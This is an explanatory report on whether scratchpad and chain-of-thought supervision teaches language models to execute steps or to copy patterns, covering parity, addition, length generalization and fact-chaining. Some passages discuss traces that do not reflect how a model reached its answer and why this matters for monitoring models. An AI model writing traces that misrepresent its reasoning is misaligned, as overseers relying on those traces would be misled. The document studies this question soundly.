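# Do supervised intermediate steps teach models to compute or to copy?

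## What intermediate supervision is, and how computing and copying would differ

Intermediate supervision is a way of training language models, the programs behind systems such as ChatGPT and Claude, on problems that take several steps. Each training example has a correct worked solution between the question and the answer, and the model learns to write out the solution before it answers. Models trained this way often score higher than models trained on answers alone, but a higher score doesn't show what they have learned. A model may carry out the steps, working out each line from the lines above it and the answer from the last line, or it may write text in the right form and get the answer some other way.

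The difference matters to anyone who wants the model to handle problems unlike those it trained on. It also matters to anyone who reads the steps as a record of how the model reached its answer, as people do when they debug a model or monitor it for bad behavior.

### One token at a time

Nearly all of these models are transformers, a type of neural network that processes text as tokens, which can be words, parts of words or single digits. To produce each token, a transformer runs the whole text so far through a fixed stack of layers, which is called a forward pass. Each layer updates a list of numbers, called activations, at every token position, and a mechanism called attention lets each position use information from earlier positions. The top layer gives a probability for every possible next token. The program picks one, adds it to the text and runs another forward pass.

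The layers work in sequence, so their number limits how many dependent operations a model can finish before it has to write something. A longer text adds positions that work in parallel, but no more layers. Inside the network, information only moves up the stack. A result in the top layer at one position can reach the bottom layer at the next only if the model writes it down as a token, which then enters as input. In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) define this depth as the length of the longest computation a model can do without passing through readable text. For the largest of Google's Gemma 3 models, they calculate an upper bound of 11,662 elementary operations in a row. This bound grows only with the logarithm of the text's length, however many steps the problem needs.

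Writing out intermediate steps lifts the cap that fixed depth puts on what a transformer can compute. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) prove in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* that a transformer of constant depth that writes T intermediate steps can compute anything a Boolean circuit of T gates can. One of their examples is composing permutations, which is like following a ball through a long series of cup swaps. According to *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023), adding steps helps little if their number grows with the logarithm of the input's length, but much more if it grows in proportion to the length, because each token can serve as "a kind of recurrent state". Pan, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Opening the Black Box*, a survey of multi-step reasoning in models, also treat depth as the main bottleneck on reasoning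 that isn't written out.

These theorems concern what a network could do with some setting of its weights, but training may find a different setting. They also matter only for problems that need a long chain of steps. Addition doesn't, because a circuit of constant depth can compute every carry at once from the digits to its right. So in theory a model could add with or without using its written steps.

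### What the model trains on

In this report, a model's trace is the text it writes, or is trained to write, before its answer. The training regimes differ in whether they include a trace and, if so, who supplies it.

Outcome-only training provides no intermediate supervision. In its simplest form, the model is given "47 + 58" and learns to produce "105" directly. The other form uses answer rewards. The model writes a trace of any kind, a program checks the final answer, and reinforcement learning makes outputs with correct answers more likely. One widely used method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), samples several outputs for the same problem and scores them against one another. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek used GRPO to train its model R1-Zero, rewarding correct answers and proper formatting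 but not the content of the trace. Such a reward favors traces that help the model reach the correct answer, even if the traces themselves are incorrect.

A gold scratchpad is a correct record of the intermediate steps, usually one that a program has generated. The term "scratchpad" comes from Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021), in *Show Your Work*, whose format for long addition gives this target for 47 + 58:

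```
4 7 + 5 8 , C: 0
4 + 5 , 5 C: 1
, 0 5 C: 1
1 0 5
```

The digit after "C:" is the carry. Seven plus eight is 15, so the second line shows a 5 and a carry of 1. Four plus five plus that carry is 10, so the third line shows a 0 in front of the 5 and another carry of 1. The last line gives 105.

An annotated rationale, written by a person or a stronger model, does the same job in ordinary language ("seven and eight make fifteen, so write the five and carry the one"). *Position* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2026) lists three sources of training traces: human annotators, search algorithms that log their work, and language models whose output someone then filters. Prose rationales skip steps that seem obvious, and a program can rarely check them line by line, so most controlled experiments use scratchpads.

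When the model already exists and the trainer wants it to imitate traces like these, the procedure is supervised fine-tuning. The model learns to predict each token of the target in turn, and while it does so it sees the correct earlier tokens, never its own guesses. This is teacher forcing. If p is the question and r₁, r₂, … are the tokens of the correct trace and answer, training maximizes

$$\sum_i \log P_\theta(r_i \mid p, r_1, \dots, r_{i-1}),$$

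where θ stands for the model's weights. At test time there is no teacher, and the model continues from whatever it has just written. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, argue that people run these two phases together too easily. A model can slip at test time because an early mistake contaminates everything after it. It can also learn the wrong thing in training, because the correct tokens already on view may offer a cheap way to guess the next one.

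Much of the dispute depends on a further consequence of teacher forcing on gold scratchpads, which is that the written carry in every training example matches the carry implied by the question. A model that looks up the written carry and a model that recomputes it from 7 and 8 therefore make the same predictions and get the same score on the training data.

### Four ways to reach 105

"Compute or copy" suggests two possibilities. At least four are worth keeping apart.

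Under step execution, the model computes each written step from the question and the earlier steps, then takes the answer from those steps. It adds 7 and 8, writes the 5 and the carry, uses the written carry when it adds 4 and 5, and assembles 105 from the finished columns. Copying the finished columns is much easier than doing the sum again, which is a decent reason to expect step execution.

Under pattern recall, the answer also depends on the written text, but the model builds each new line from fragments it saw in training. For example, it has often seen 4 + 5 with an incoming carry of 1 lead to a 0 and another carry, so it writes that. It fails when it needs a fragment it has never seen. *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures* (Chang, Park and colleagues, 2025) defines pattern matching precisely for tasks that map an input to a single output.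 Two pieces of input count as equivalent if they appear in at least k shared contexts in the training data and swapping one for the other never changes the output. A learner that relies only on such swaps can handle only the inputs they connect to a training example. Applying this idea to traces lets an experimenter predict where recall should fail before running any test.

Computing and copying are hard to distinguish in column addition because two digits and an incoming carry make only 200 combinations. A model that has memorized all 200 and applies them in the right order is, for practical purposes, executing the algorithm. Recall and execution differ only where the training data leave something out.

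On the direct route, the model computes the answer from the question inside the network, and the written steps don't affect it. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) uses the term "pre-committed answer" for one that the network has determined before it writes the first step. The network could also compute the answer from the question just before stating it, still without using the steps. The direct route is quite plausible for a sum as small as 47 + 58, since the answer has probably appeared in the training data of a model trained on much of the web.

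Extra-token computation is the least intuitive of the four. Every additional position passes through all the layers and can hold a partial result in its activations, whatever its token is. One position might hold 7 + 8 and another 4 + 5, and the answer position could combine them whatever digits are written. Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, study the limiting case, in which a row of dots replaces the steps. *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers* (2025) proves that meaningless tokens enlarge what such a network can compute. But they add only parallel computation. As Pfau and colleagues explain, a transformer with any polynomial number of dots stays within the complexity class TC⁰, roughly the problems that a constant-depth circuit can solve in parallel, because a dot carries no result from the last layer back to the first.

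Suppose we let the model write the first column, replace its carry of 1 with a 0, and let it continue. A model that executes its steps adds 4, 5 and 0, and answers 95. A model that uses the direct route still answers 105. Pattern recall also gives 95, since 4 + 5 without a carry is a familiar fragment. Extra-token computation gives 105, because it doesn't depend on the value of the changed digit.

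One model can do several of these things, because a transformer can use both the question and the steps when it writes its answer. *How Likely Do LLMs with CoT Mimic Human Reasoning?* (Bao, Zhang et al., 2024) represents the options as causal diagrams. In a causal chain, the question determines the steps and the steps determine the answer, which fits both execution and recall. With a common cause, the question determines the steps and the answer separately, as on the direct route. In a full connection, the answer depends on both the question and the steps. A model might answer two-digit sums directly and execute the steps for ten-digit ones. It might also favour 105 based on the question but give a different answer if the steps contain a wrong carry.

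### Telling them apart

Without the edit, all four hypotheses predict the answer 105. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that qualitatively different mechanisms can produce the same answers, so accuracy alone cannot identify which one a model used.

A valid trace doesn't show that the model used it to compute the answer. A trace is valid if every step is correct for the problem, as checked by a program. But teacher forcing rewards correct trace tokens whether or not the answer depends on them. On familiar problems, a model on the direct route can therefore write a perfect scratchpad and then ignore it, and a model that recalls fragments will have all the fragments it needs. Nwadike and colleagues distinguish validity from faithfulness, which is whether the trace reflects the information the model relied on. A trace can have either property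 without the other.

The hypotheses do diverge under four kinds of test.

| | Longer problems | Steps corrupted in training | Carry edited to 0 at test time | Traces checked by program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step execution | Slow decline as small errors add up | Large loss of accuracy | 95 | Valid traces accompany right answers, on unfamiliar problems too |
| Pattern recall | Holds until a needed fragment is missing | Model repeats the bad fragments, and answers suffer | 95, if the fragment is familiar | Trace breaks at the missing fragment, and the answer with it |
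| Direct route | Same limits as training on answers alone | Little change | 105 | Right answers can follow invalid traces |
| Extra-token computation | Helps with parallel work, fails on long chains | Little change if the trace keeps its length | 105 | Right answers can follow invalid traces |

Longer problems test length generalization, the ability to solve problems that need more steps or longer inputs than any in training. They are one kind of out-of-distribution problem, meaning a problem that differs from the training set in some specified way. Failure is hard to interpret because a model can execute every step and still fail. If it gets each step right 99 percent of the time, it completes a 200-step trace without error only about 13 percent of the time. It may also lose its place among more digits than it had to keep in order during training. Success is more informative because it is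 evidence against the direct route when the chain is too long for the model's layers, and against recall when the problem requires fragments the model has not seen.

To corrupt steps in training, experimenters keep the correct answer and change the steps before it. They might alter digits or use a swapped trace, which is a well-formed trace from a different problem. If accuracy doesn't drop, the model did not need correct steps to reach it. This doesn't show that a model trained on gold scratchpads ignores them too, because the two models are trained separately and training on broken steps encourages a model to find the answer another way. The result also depends on the kind of corruption. If every carry is wrong in the same way, a model can learn the altered rule and undo its effect at the end.

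Edits at test time avoid this problem because they probe the model in question. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, insert a mistake into one step, let the model continue and see whether the answer changes. They present each of their tests as a way to rule out one kind of failure, and consider none conclusive. An answer of 95 shows fairly clearly that the model used the written carry, at least for this sum. An answer of 105 is harder to interpret. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, sort the continuations after such an edit into silent bypass, self-correction and error propagation. A model that writes "wait, 7 + 8 leaves a carry of 1" and then answers 105 has corrected itself, and it may be executing steps more carefully than one that answers 95. So the experimenter has to read the continuation as well as the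 answer. Even a model that answers 105 without writing a correction could have recomputed the carry from 7 and 8 and then used it as the algorithm requires.

Checking the validity of traces with a program is most informative on unfamiliar problems. There, a right answer after an invalid trace shows that the model did not derive that answer by correct written steps. The model may still have done useful work internally, as Puduppully and colleagues point out. The result also does not distinguish the direct route from extra-token computation. To test for that difference, an experimenter can delete the trace or replace it with dots. A model using the direct route should remain as accurate after either change, while one that needs the extra positions should succeed with the dots and fail when the trace is deleted. The test with dots is fair only if the model has trained with them, because otherwise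 it may fail simply because the input is unfamiliar.

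## Addition and parity on inputs longer than those trained on

When Nye and colleagues introduced scratchpad training in 2021, they also tested it on longer problems than those in training. They fine-tuned pretrained models of 2 million to 1 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) on 100,000 sums of numbers with up to eight digits. Some models learned to write a column-by-column scratchpad before the answer, and others to give the answer directly. On sums of nine- and ten-digit numbers, the models without a scratchpad failed completely. Among the models with a scratchpad, larger ones did better.

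Nye and colleagues expected this because activations inside a network can be slightly off, and the errors build up over a long computation. A written carry is either 0 or 1, so the next column starts from an exact value.

Scratchpads helped on other tasks too. For polynomials of degree three or less, writing out the value of each term raised a fine-tuned model's accuracy from 31.8 to 50.7 percent. For short artificial Python programs, writing the variables' values after each executed line raised accuracy from 20 to 41.5 percent. But with only 374 human-written programming tasks to train on, the model that wrote program traces got 5 percent of the tasks right, while the model that predicted outputs directly got 10 percent. Adding model-generated programs to the training data then improved the results with traces but worsened direct prediction.

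Two extra digits is a short extrapolation. A model that had learned column addition as a procedure should also be able to add 20-digit numbers, with some loss of accuracy from occasional slips. These results don't show whether any of the models could.

### Early steps fail on long inputs

Anil, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring Length Generalization in Large Language Models*, tested longer extrapolations and got a much less encouraging result. One of their tasks was parity, which asks whether the number of 1s in a string of bits is odd. The obvious step-by-step solution is to read the bits from left to right and keep a running parity that flips at every 1. The scratchpad records the running parity, so for the input 0 1 1 0 1 the model writes 0 1 0 0 1, and the last 1 means "odd". Each step depends only on the new bit and the previous parity, so there are four possible cases.

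One study fine-tuned pretrained Google models to compute parity with intermediate steps, training them on strings of up to about 20 bits and testing them on strings of up to 40. Accuracy was high within the trained range and dropped quickly beyond it, much as it did for models trained on answers alone. The same happened when the models had to work out the final value of a variable in a short program of True and False assignments.

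Anil and colleagues plotted the accuracy of scratchpad steps against their position, for inputs of different lengths. Once the input was longer than any in training, even the early steps became inaccurate. An accumulation of occasional errors can't explain this. The fifth step needs the same two pieces of information on a 40-bit string as on a 20-bit string, so a model that had learned the procedure and made only occasional errors should be equally accurate on both.

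There were two more mundane possible explanations. First, the bit that a step needs is about 10 places back in the text in a 10-bit problem and about 40 places back in a 40-bit one. The models learned separate attention adjustments for different ranges of distance, so training on short strings might leave the adjustments for long distances untrained. Second, training on short strings also teaches a model to produce its end-of-sequence token, which signals that it has finished, after few steps.

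Anil and colleagues tested both explanations at once by padding the inputs and scratchpads with dummy tokens, so that every example had the same total length and the relevant bit was always the same distance away. The padding helped, but the models still did badly on longer strings.

Hiding tokens did solve the problem. Anil and colleagues trained further models on the padded format while masking the input bits, the earlier scratchpad entries, or both, wherever the next step didn't need them. With both masked, the models extrapolated perfectly. The irrelevant input bits did more harm than the irrelevant scratchpad entries. Masking leaves the model only the four-case rule to apply, so these models could clearly learn the rule. Without masking, the ability to find the next bit didn't carry over to longer strings.

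A test without fine-tuning supports the same conclusion. Anil and colleagues rewrote parity as a story about a coin that various people flip or leave alone. Given a few short solved examples before the question, their largest pretrained model wrote scratchpads of up to 20 steps with fair accuracy. When they fine-tuned a model on inputs that included such examples, its error rate per step stayed roughly constant along the scratchpad, as one would expect from a model that executes each step and occasionally makes an error. Unlike the bits in the string, every flip in the story has a number and a person's name, and the scratchpad repeats both. This may matter because the model can find the next flip by matching labels instead of measuring distance.

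### Why parity is hard to learn from answers and easy from steps

Models trained on answers alone seem to solve parity by counting. In another experiment, Anil and colleagues fixed the strings at 30 bits and varied the number of 1s. A model trained on strings with 10 to 20 ones was perfect in that range and no better than chance outside it. This is what one would expect if the model counts the 1s in parallel and has learned separately whether each count in its training data is odd or even, since it would not have learned the answer for a count such as 23.

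*Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2022) explains why such solutions are readily available. An automaton is a machine with a fixed set of states that moves between them as it reads each symbol, and running parity is about the simplest example. Liu and colleagues prove that a transformer can imitate any finite automaton with far fewer than one layer per symbol. The number of layers only has to grow with the logarithm of the input length, and parity needs just one layer, in which attention adds up the bits and the rest of the layer converts the total to odd or even. They call these solutions shortcuts, and find that models learn them through ordinary training across a wide range of automata, but that the learned shortcuts do poorly on new lengths. When they trained models with a scratchpad and made attention favor recent tokens, the models learned to update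 one state at a time, as a recurrent network does.

The direct route is therefore possible for parity, but training has to find it. Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *How Far Can Transformers Reason?*, offer a general account of when it can. Suppose the answer is the parity of k particular bits out of n, and the learner doesn't know which k. Writing each bit as +1 or −1, the target is

$$y = x_1 x_2 \cdots x_k .$$

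Anyone who knows only k − 1 or fewer of these bits still has a 50 percent chance of guessing y. Gradient descent, the standard training method, repeatedly adjusts the weights in whatever direction makes predictions slightly better, and here no partial solution makes them better. Abbe and Sandon proved in earlier work that, under standard assumptions, networks of polynomial size cannot learn this target in polynomial time if both k and n − k grow with n.

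Abbe and colleagues generalize the idea to a quantity they call the globality degree. This is the smallest number of input positions S for which

$$I\big(X[S], \hat P_X ;\, Y\big) = n^{-O(1)},$$

where I is mutual information (how much one thing tells about another), X[S] is the tokens at those positions, P̂ is a tally of how often each token occurs in the input, and Y is the answer. In words, it is how many tokens a learner must look at together, given the tally, before they tell it anything useful about the answer. They conjecture that a transformer trained from scratch can efficiently get better than chance only when this number stays constant as inputs grow.

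Written steps change the number dramatically. If the scratchpad records the running product, each entry is

$$y_i = y_{i-1}\, x_i ,$$

which depends on just two visible tokens. The globality degree drops from k to 2, and the transformers that Abbe and colleagues trained this way learned the task easily.

This argument doesn't fully apply to the parity problem that Anil and colleagues used, where the answer depends on every bit. The tally there gives the number of 1s, which determines the answer, so their models could learn the problem by counting. Counting gets harder as strings grow, because the network has to reliably distinguish a count of 38 from a count of 39 and give opposite answers for them.

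The steps also have to be supervised, at least for a network that starts from random weights. Abbe and colleagues consider a model that can write any text before its answer and is trained only on whether the answer is right. They prove for one graph problem, and conjecture in general, that this extra space doesn't let the model overcome the barrier. So correct steps help a model learn in some way beyond giving it room to compute. A pretrained model that already writes sensible steps starts from a better position, and we can infer little from the theorem about what happens when such a model trains on answer rewards.

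### Two scratchpads for the same problem

Easy steps in this sense aren't enough for extrapolation, since the running-parity scratchpad of Anil and colleagues also needs only two tokens per step. Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023) propose a stricter condition in *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*. They write candidate algorithms in RASP-L, a small programming language in which each line corresponds to an operation that one transformer layer can perform. RASP-L has no loops, because a forward pass has a fixed number of layers. It also forbids arithmetic on positions, so a program can't look up "the bit n places back", but it can find an earlier copy of the current token and read what came after it. They conjecture that a transformer will tend to extrapolate to longer inputs if a short RASP-L program predicts the next token correctly at every length, and if the training data are varied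 enough to rule out any shorter program that works only on the training lengths.

For parity, they designed a scratchpad to fit this condition. Every bit gets a label, and the scratchpad lists the labels of the 1s with the running parity between them, using + for even and − for odd. In this format, the string 0 1 1 0 1 becomes:

```
input:       a 0 b 1 c 1 d 0 e 1 >
scratchpad:  + b - c + e -
```

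The model writes the next label by finding its previous label in the input and looking for the next 1 after it. It writes the next sign by flipping the previous one. Neither operation depends on the length of the string.

For comparison, they tried a shorter scratchpad that may look more natural to a person. The model first writes the number of 1s modulo 10 and then the parity of that number. The second step is easy because the model only has to learn which digits are odd. But the model still has to do the hard part, counting the 1s, in a single forward pass.

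Zhou and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch, with 20 runs per setting. With labels, some of the models trained on strings of up to 30 bits were perfect on 50-bit strings, as were all of those trained on up to 40 bits. The counting format has much shorter outputs, but models took longer to learn it and extrapolated much less well with it. Without a scratchpad, the models couldn't even fit the training set. The models that Anil and colleagues trained on answers did fit their training set, but its strings had at most 30 bits. Zhou and colleagues compared training speeds on strings of up to 45 bits, where counting is considerably harder.

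The conjecture also predicts that some scratchpads hurt performance, and Zhou and colleagues found one that did. Without a scratchpad, their models could name the most frequent symbol in a sequence and generalized well to longer sequences, because a short RASP-L program can compute the answer. A scratchpad that required a longer program slowed training and made the final answers less accurate on longer sequences.

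Zhou and colleagues' results on addition make it harder to separate training on steps from training on answers. They labeled the digits and gave no scratchpad. When the model wrote the sum from its last digit to its first, most runs that had trained on more than 40 digits were perfect on 50-digit sums with the longest possible chain of carries. When it wrote the sum in the usual order, none of the runs extrapolated to such sums. In reverse order, the model can work out the carry for each new digit from the digit it has just written and the two digits above it, so the answer serves as its own scratchpad. In the usual order, the first digit may depend on every column to its right. Even so, models learned to extrapolate in the usual order after training on many more sums with long carry chains.

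### Traces that always had six steps

In the experiments so far, longer problems also had longer inputs. Abbe and colleagues separated problem length from input length. Their input lists 24 connections between 24 points, which form either one big loop or two separate ones, and the model must decide whether two given points lie on the same loop. This is very hard to learn from answers alone. A model with 10 million parameters failed to learn it in 100,000 training iterations when the loops had seven or more points. The task becomes easy with a scratchpad, where the model uses depth-first search, starting at the first point and writing down each next point until it reaches the second point or returns to the start.

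In training, the walk always took 6 steps. Either the two points were 6 apart on the big loop, or the first point was on a loop of 6 and the other 18 points formed a second loop. In the test, the walk took 12 steps, but the number of points and connections stayed the same, so the input had no unfamiliar positions. The model quickly reached perfect accuracy on the training version but failed on the test version.

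Abbe and colleagues conclude that the model had overfitted to the number of steps. Their training data made this easy, because a model that always stops after six steps gets every training example right. Zhou and colleagues found something similar in a task where the model counts from one number to another. Models extrapolated well after training on sequences of many lengths, but not at all after training on a single length.

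The repair that Abbe and colleagues propose is the inductive scratchpad. It suits any problem in which the same operation g turns each state into the next, given the question Q:

$$s[k] = g(Q,\, s[k-1]).$$

A special token separates the states in the text. While the model writes a new state, an attention mask hides all earlier states except the most recent, and renumbered positions place that one directly after the question. The input therefore doesn't indicate whether the model is on step 3 or step 11. With this change, the model trained on 6-step walks handled 12-step ones.

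The same method extended parity from 30 bits in training to 50 or 55 in testing, depending on the run. It extended addition from 10 digits to 18 with random spaces between the digits of the input, and from 4 digits to 26 with a less natural format that shifts the numbers along at each step.

In the ordinary scratchpad, steps 7 to 12 occupy output positions that the model never used in training and follow more earlier states than it ever saw. The inductive scratchpad removes both difficulties at once. Its success therefore shows that the model could learn the single step, but it doesn't show which difficulty had stopped the model from continuing.

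### A proof, and what it assumes

Earlier theory covered what transformers can express and which targets they can learn, but not whether training on short chains of steps leads to a solution that works on long ones. Huang, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization*, prove that it can for a family of puzzles called LEGO. Each puzzle gives the value of one variable and a chain of rules, such as "x₁ is x₀ flipped" and "x₂ is the same as x₁". The model writes out the value of each variable in turn by finding the rule for the next variable and applying it to the latest value. Parity is a puzzle of this kind in which each variable has two possible values.

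How far the model extrapolates depends on the rules. In one case, exactly one rule leads from any given value to any other, as when each rule turns a dial by a different number of notches. A model trained only on chains of one and two steps is then almost always right on chains of up to about d^c steps, where d is the size of the vocabulary and c is a constant between 0 and 1.

In the other case, the rules are all the ways to rearrange n items, and the value is the position of one item, like a ball under one of n shuffled cups. Here Huang and colleagues can prove extrapolation only to a constant multiple of the training length, because (n − 1)! different shuffles take the ball from one given cup to another. A model may attend to the wrong rule in the chain and still write the correct next position, because that rule happens to move the ball to the same place. Training doesn't penalize this,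 so attention never settles fully on the right rule. This does no harm on a short chain, but a long chain has many more wrong rules to draw attention away. A trace can therefore be valid at every step even though the model attended partly to the wrong rules.

Huang and colleagues also prove that a model can get around this limit by solving chains twice as long as those it has trained on, training on its own solutions, and repeating. Each round doubles its range, up to the longest chain that the number of available variable names allows. With five or more cups, a transformer of constant depth can't solve the puzzle for long chains without written steps, unless a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory is false. Earlier proofs about training on steps dealt with tasks such as parity, which a transformer can in principle solve without them.

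The results hold under strict conditions, including a very large vocabulary. The transformer has a single layer and no position encoding. The part of the network that applies rules is trained first, on one-step chains, and is then frozen while the attention is trained on two-step chains. Most of the attention weights are held at zero, and the trainable ones serve to match variable names. Huang and colleagues define accuracy one step at a time, with the correct earlier steps supplied. When the model writes a chain of L steps itself, the chance of at least one error is at most L times the average error per step. This stays small as long as the error per step shrinks fast enough as the vocabulary grows.

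The setup effectively removes the obstacle that Anil and colleagues ran into, because the model has no distances to measure and can only look things up by name. Gradient descent then finds the procedure, and experiments with a six-position dial and with shuffles of five items showed the difference expected from the proof. These results don't establish whether an ordinary transformer with many layers and a position encoding would learn the same solution.

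### Failure with the right rule in place

A model can fail on longer problems even if it learned the algorithm. *Algorithmic Scratchpads and Curriculum Staging for Arithmetic Reasoning in Tiny Transformers* (Kasliwal, 2026) reports that a small model trained on addition scratchpads got 510 of 514 sums right when the numbers had up to three digits, and 0 of 486 when they had four. This result is compatible with almost any account of what the model learned. The tokenizer keeps many two- and three-digit numbers as single tokens but splits four-digit numbers irregularly, and Kasliwal acknowledges that this may explain the collapse. The scratchpad also breaks each number into hundreds, tens and ones, so a four-digit sum needs a line for thousands that the model had never practiced. In addition, each architecture had only one training run.

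The counting task of Zhou and colleagues is a clear example of models failing despite having the right rule. When the count so far was replaced with random numbers, trained models still wrote the last number plus one nearly every time, even on sequences much longer than those in training. This is good evidence that they were using the written text and applying the correct rule to it. Models that extrapolated poorly to long sequences tended to fail by producing the end-of-sequence token too early.

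Anil and colleagues found that models with the same architecture, the same data and nearly the same loss on familiar lengths could perform very differently on longer inputs, depending only on settings such as the learning rate. Models can also fail on longer inputs because some positions received no training. Zhou and colleagues avoided this problem by filling the model's context with several examples and shifting them, so that every position received some training. Without such precautions, failure on longer inputs is weak evidence that the model cannot carry out a step. The same is true of length tests on mazes and grade-school word problems.

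### Copying as part of the algorithm

Success at length raises a different question, because some of the best results come from scratchpads that consist mostly of copying. Hou, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Length Generalization with Turing Programs*, took their format from the Turing machine, an abstract computer that reads and writes one cell at a time on a long tape. From one step to the next, almost all of the tape stays the same. Their scratchpads therefore rewrite the whole problem at every step with one small edit. In this format, 2758 + 364 becomes:

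```
2758+364
275i+36e(1,2)
27f+3g(1,22)
2h+d(1,122)
c+^(0,3122)
3122
```

The letters stand for the digits in the current column, with a for 0, b for 1 and so on up to j for 9. The brackets contain the carry and the answer so far. In the second line, 8 plus 4 gives a carry of 1 and a final digit of 2. The next line drops the 8 and the 4 and adds the next column.

After training on numbers of up to 50 digits, a 150-million-parameter model added 100-digit numbers with 98 percent accuracy. It was about as accurate when multiplying 100-digit numbers by a one-digit or three-digit number. These results depended on a position scheme called Hard-ALiBi, in which some attention heads attend only to the last few tokens and others attend to the whole context without position information. Previous work had shown that this scheme lets transformers copy text much longer than any they trained on, and Hou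 and colleagues reasoned that a scratchpad made of copies would also work on longer inputs.

Their test is unusually informative because the model can attend only to about the last 500 tokens. In a 100-digit sum, each early line takes up around 200 tokens, so the original question drops out of the window within a few lines. After that, the model can use only its own recent lines, and anything it computed at earlier positions is gone too. It can't be working out the answer directly from the question or using the extra tokens merely as room to compute, so it must be doing the whole calculation through the written steps.

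Accuracy on the longest sums varied a lot between training runs. Hou and colleagues also trained models to imitate ten randomly generated Turing machines. These models were almost perfect on tapes two to three times longer than the training ones, but the test covered only a single step of the machine, so errors might still build up over a full run.

Most of what the model writes in such a scratchpad is copied, but carrying unchanged digits forward is part of the algorithm, so the model can still reasonably be said to be computing. This copying differs from pattern recall, which takes text from the training data rather than from the problem at hand. Longer inputs do little to test for recall because they contain no new steps. A 100-digit sum uses the same 200 combinations of two digits and a carry as a 50-digit one, and parity has only four cases, so a model that has memorized them all and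 can keep track of its position will also extrapolate.

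## New combinations of steps seen in training

Testing for recall requires leaving something out of the training data, either a combination of familiar steps or a single step. The results of such tests seem to conflict. Models that wrote out their steps combined facts in new ways almost perfectly, but they failed at 47 + 48 when one column sum was missing from training, and at letter puzzles that used only operations they had mastered.

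### Two facts and the link between them

Yao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Compositional Generalization from Learned Skills via CoT Training*, trained small transformers on an artificial world of 2,000 entities and 200 relations. Each fact connects two entities by a relation, such as "Lima, capital of, Peru". Each entity has 20 facts, which makes 40,000 in all. Two facts form a chain if the first ends with the entity that begins the second. For example, Peru links "Lima, capital of, Peru" to "Peru, has natural feature, Andes". Together they yield the question "Lima, capital of, has natural feature", and the answer is "Andes".

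The models learned every fact individually. They also trained on chains of facts, about 274,000 in the main experiment, but these chains used only 95 percent of the facts. Some models learned to give the answer directly, and others learned to write the link before the answer ("Peru, Andes"). The test questions were all new chains, some built from the same 95 percent of facts and others from the remaining 5 percent, which the models had seen only individually.

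Without the written link, a model learned the first kind only long after it had memorized its training set, and it never learned the second kind, even after millions of training steps. With the written link, a model was nearly perfect on the first kind within about 4,000 steps and then learned the second. A version with only two layers reached 99.4 percent on the second kind.

Questions of the second kind were new in one way, because the model had never used any of their facts in a chain. Their pairs of relations may not have been new, though Yao and colleagues describe them as never occurring together in training. They report splitting the facts into two sets. If the split was random, the 274,000 training chains would have covered nearly all of the 40,000 ordered pairs that 200 relations can form.

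*Compositional Capabilities of Autoregressive Transformers* (Ramesh, Lubana and colleagues, 2023) suggests why a model that answers directly would fail on new combinations of steps. In a single forward pass, the second operation must happen in a later layer than the first because it needs the first one's result. To use any operation in either position, a model may need copies of it at several depths. If a fact never came second in a training chain, nothing in training would lead the model to store a copy in the later layers. Writing out the intermediate result avoids this problem, because the second lookup then gets its own forward pass and can use the same layers as the first.

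### Inside the network

Yao and colleagues used two standard tools to check whether the models work this way. One, the logit lens, takes the activations at some layer and position and feeds them directly into the part of the network that normally turns the final layer's output into a prediction. The highest-scoring token roughly indicates what the network has computed by that point.

Causal tracing tests whether the output depends on a particular activation. The experimenter runs the model on a question, then runs it again with one token replaced so that the prediction changes. The experimenter then repeats the original run with a single activation copied from the altered one. If the top prediction stays the same, the experimenter discards that activation. The remaining activations form a circuit, a map of the route that information takes through the network.

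In the eight-layer model trained with written links, the circuit had two stages. In the first, the model looked up the link, which became readable at layer 3 for chains of familiar facts and at layer 5 for the harder kind, and then wrote it down. In the second, the answer depended on the written link and the second relation, and the first entity and first relation were no longer part of the circuit.

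This is good evidence of step execution. If the model took the direct route, its answer would have to depend on "Lima" and "capital of", because without the link those words determine which country the question is about. In the circuit, only the link carries that information forward. The test resembles editing a written carry to see whether the sum changes, and the result is what we would expect if the model executes the steps. However, the test can miss some influences, because the diagram omits any activation that affects the answer without changing the top prediction.

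A model trained on chains of two facts couldn't answer questions that needed three. When Yao and colleagues split each of these questions into two overlapping two-fact questions, the model did well, so it had learned the necessary steps but didn't continue past the second. With three-fact chains added to the training set, the model scored above 90 percent on both two-fact and three-fact questions, and its circuit gained a third stage.

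### Errors in the link and errors in the answer

Yao and colleagues also trained the two-layer model for 20,000 steps on chains in which they had replaced some entities with random ones. The table shows its accuracy in percent, first on new chains of familiar facts and then on chains of facts it had seen only individually.

| Training chains with errors | Only the answer wrong | Only the link wrong | Both wrong |
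|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 99.0 / 97.8 | 53.3 / 51.3 | 55.4 / 53.7 |
| 20% | 95.1 / 77.6 | 10.6 / 7.5 | 11.5 / 8.4 |
| 40% | 86.6 / 49.1 | 1.8 / 0.3 | 2.1 / 0.3 |

Errors in both the link and the answer do far more damage than errors in the answer alone, and nearly all of the extra damage comes from the errors in the link. Correcting the answer while leaving the link wrong doesn't help at all.

One reason is that a wrong link makes both steps false. If Peru replaces France in the chain from Paris through France to Europe, the model learns that Paris is the capital of Peru and that Peru is in Europe. Making the answer random as well just replaces one false second step with another. When only the answer is wrong, the first step is still true.

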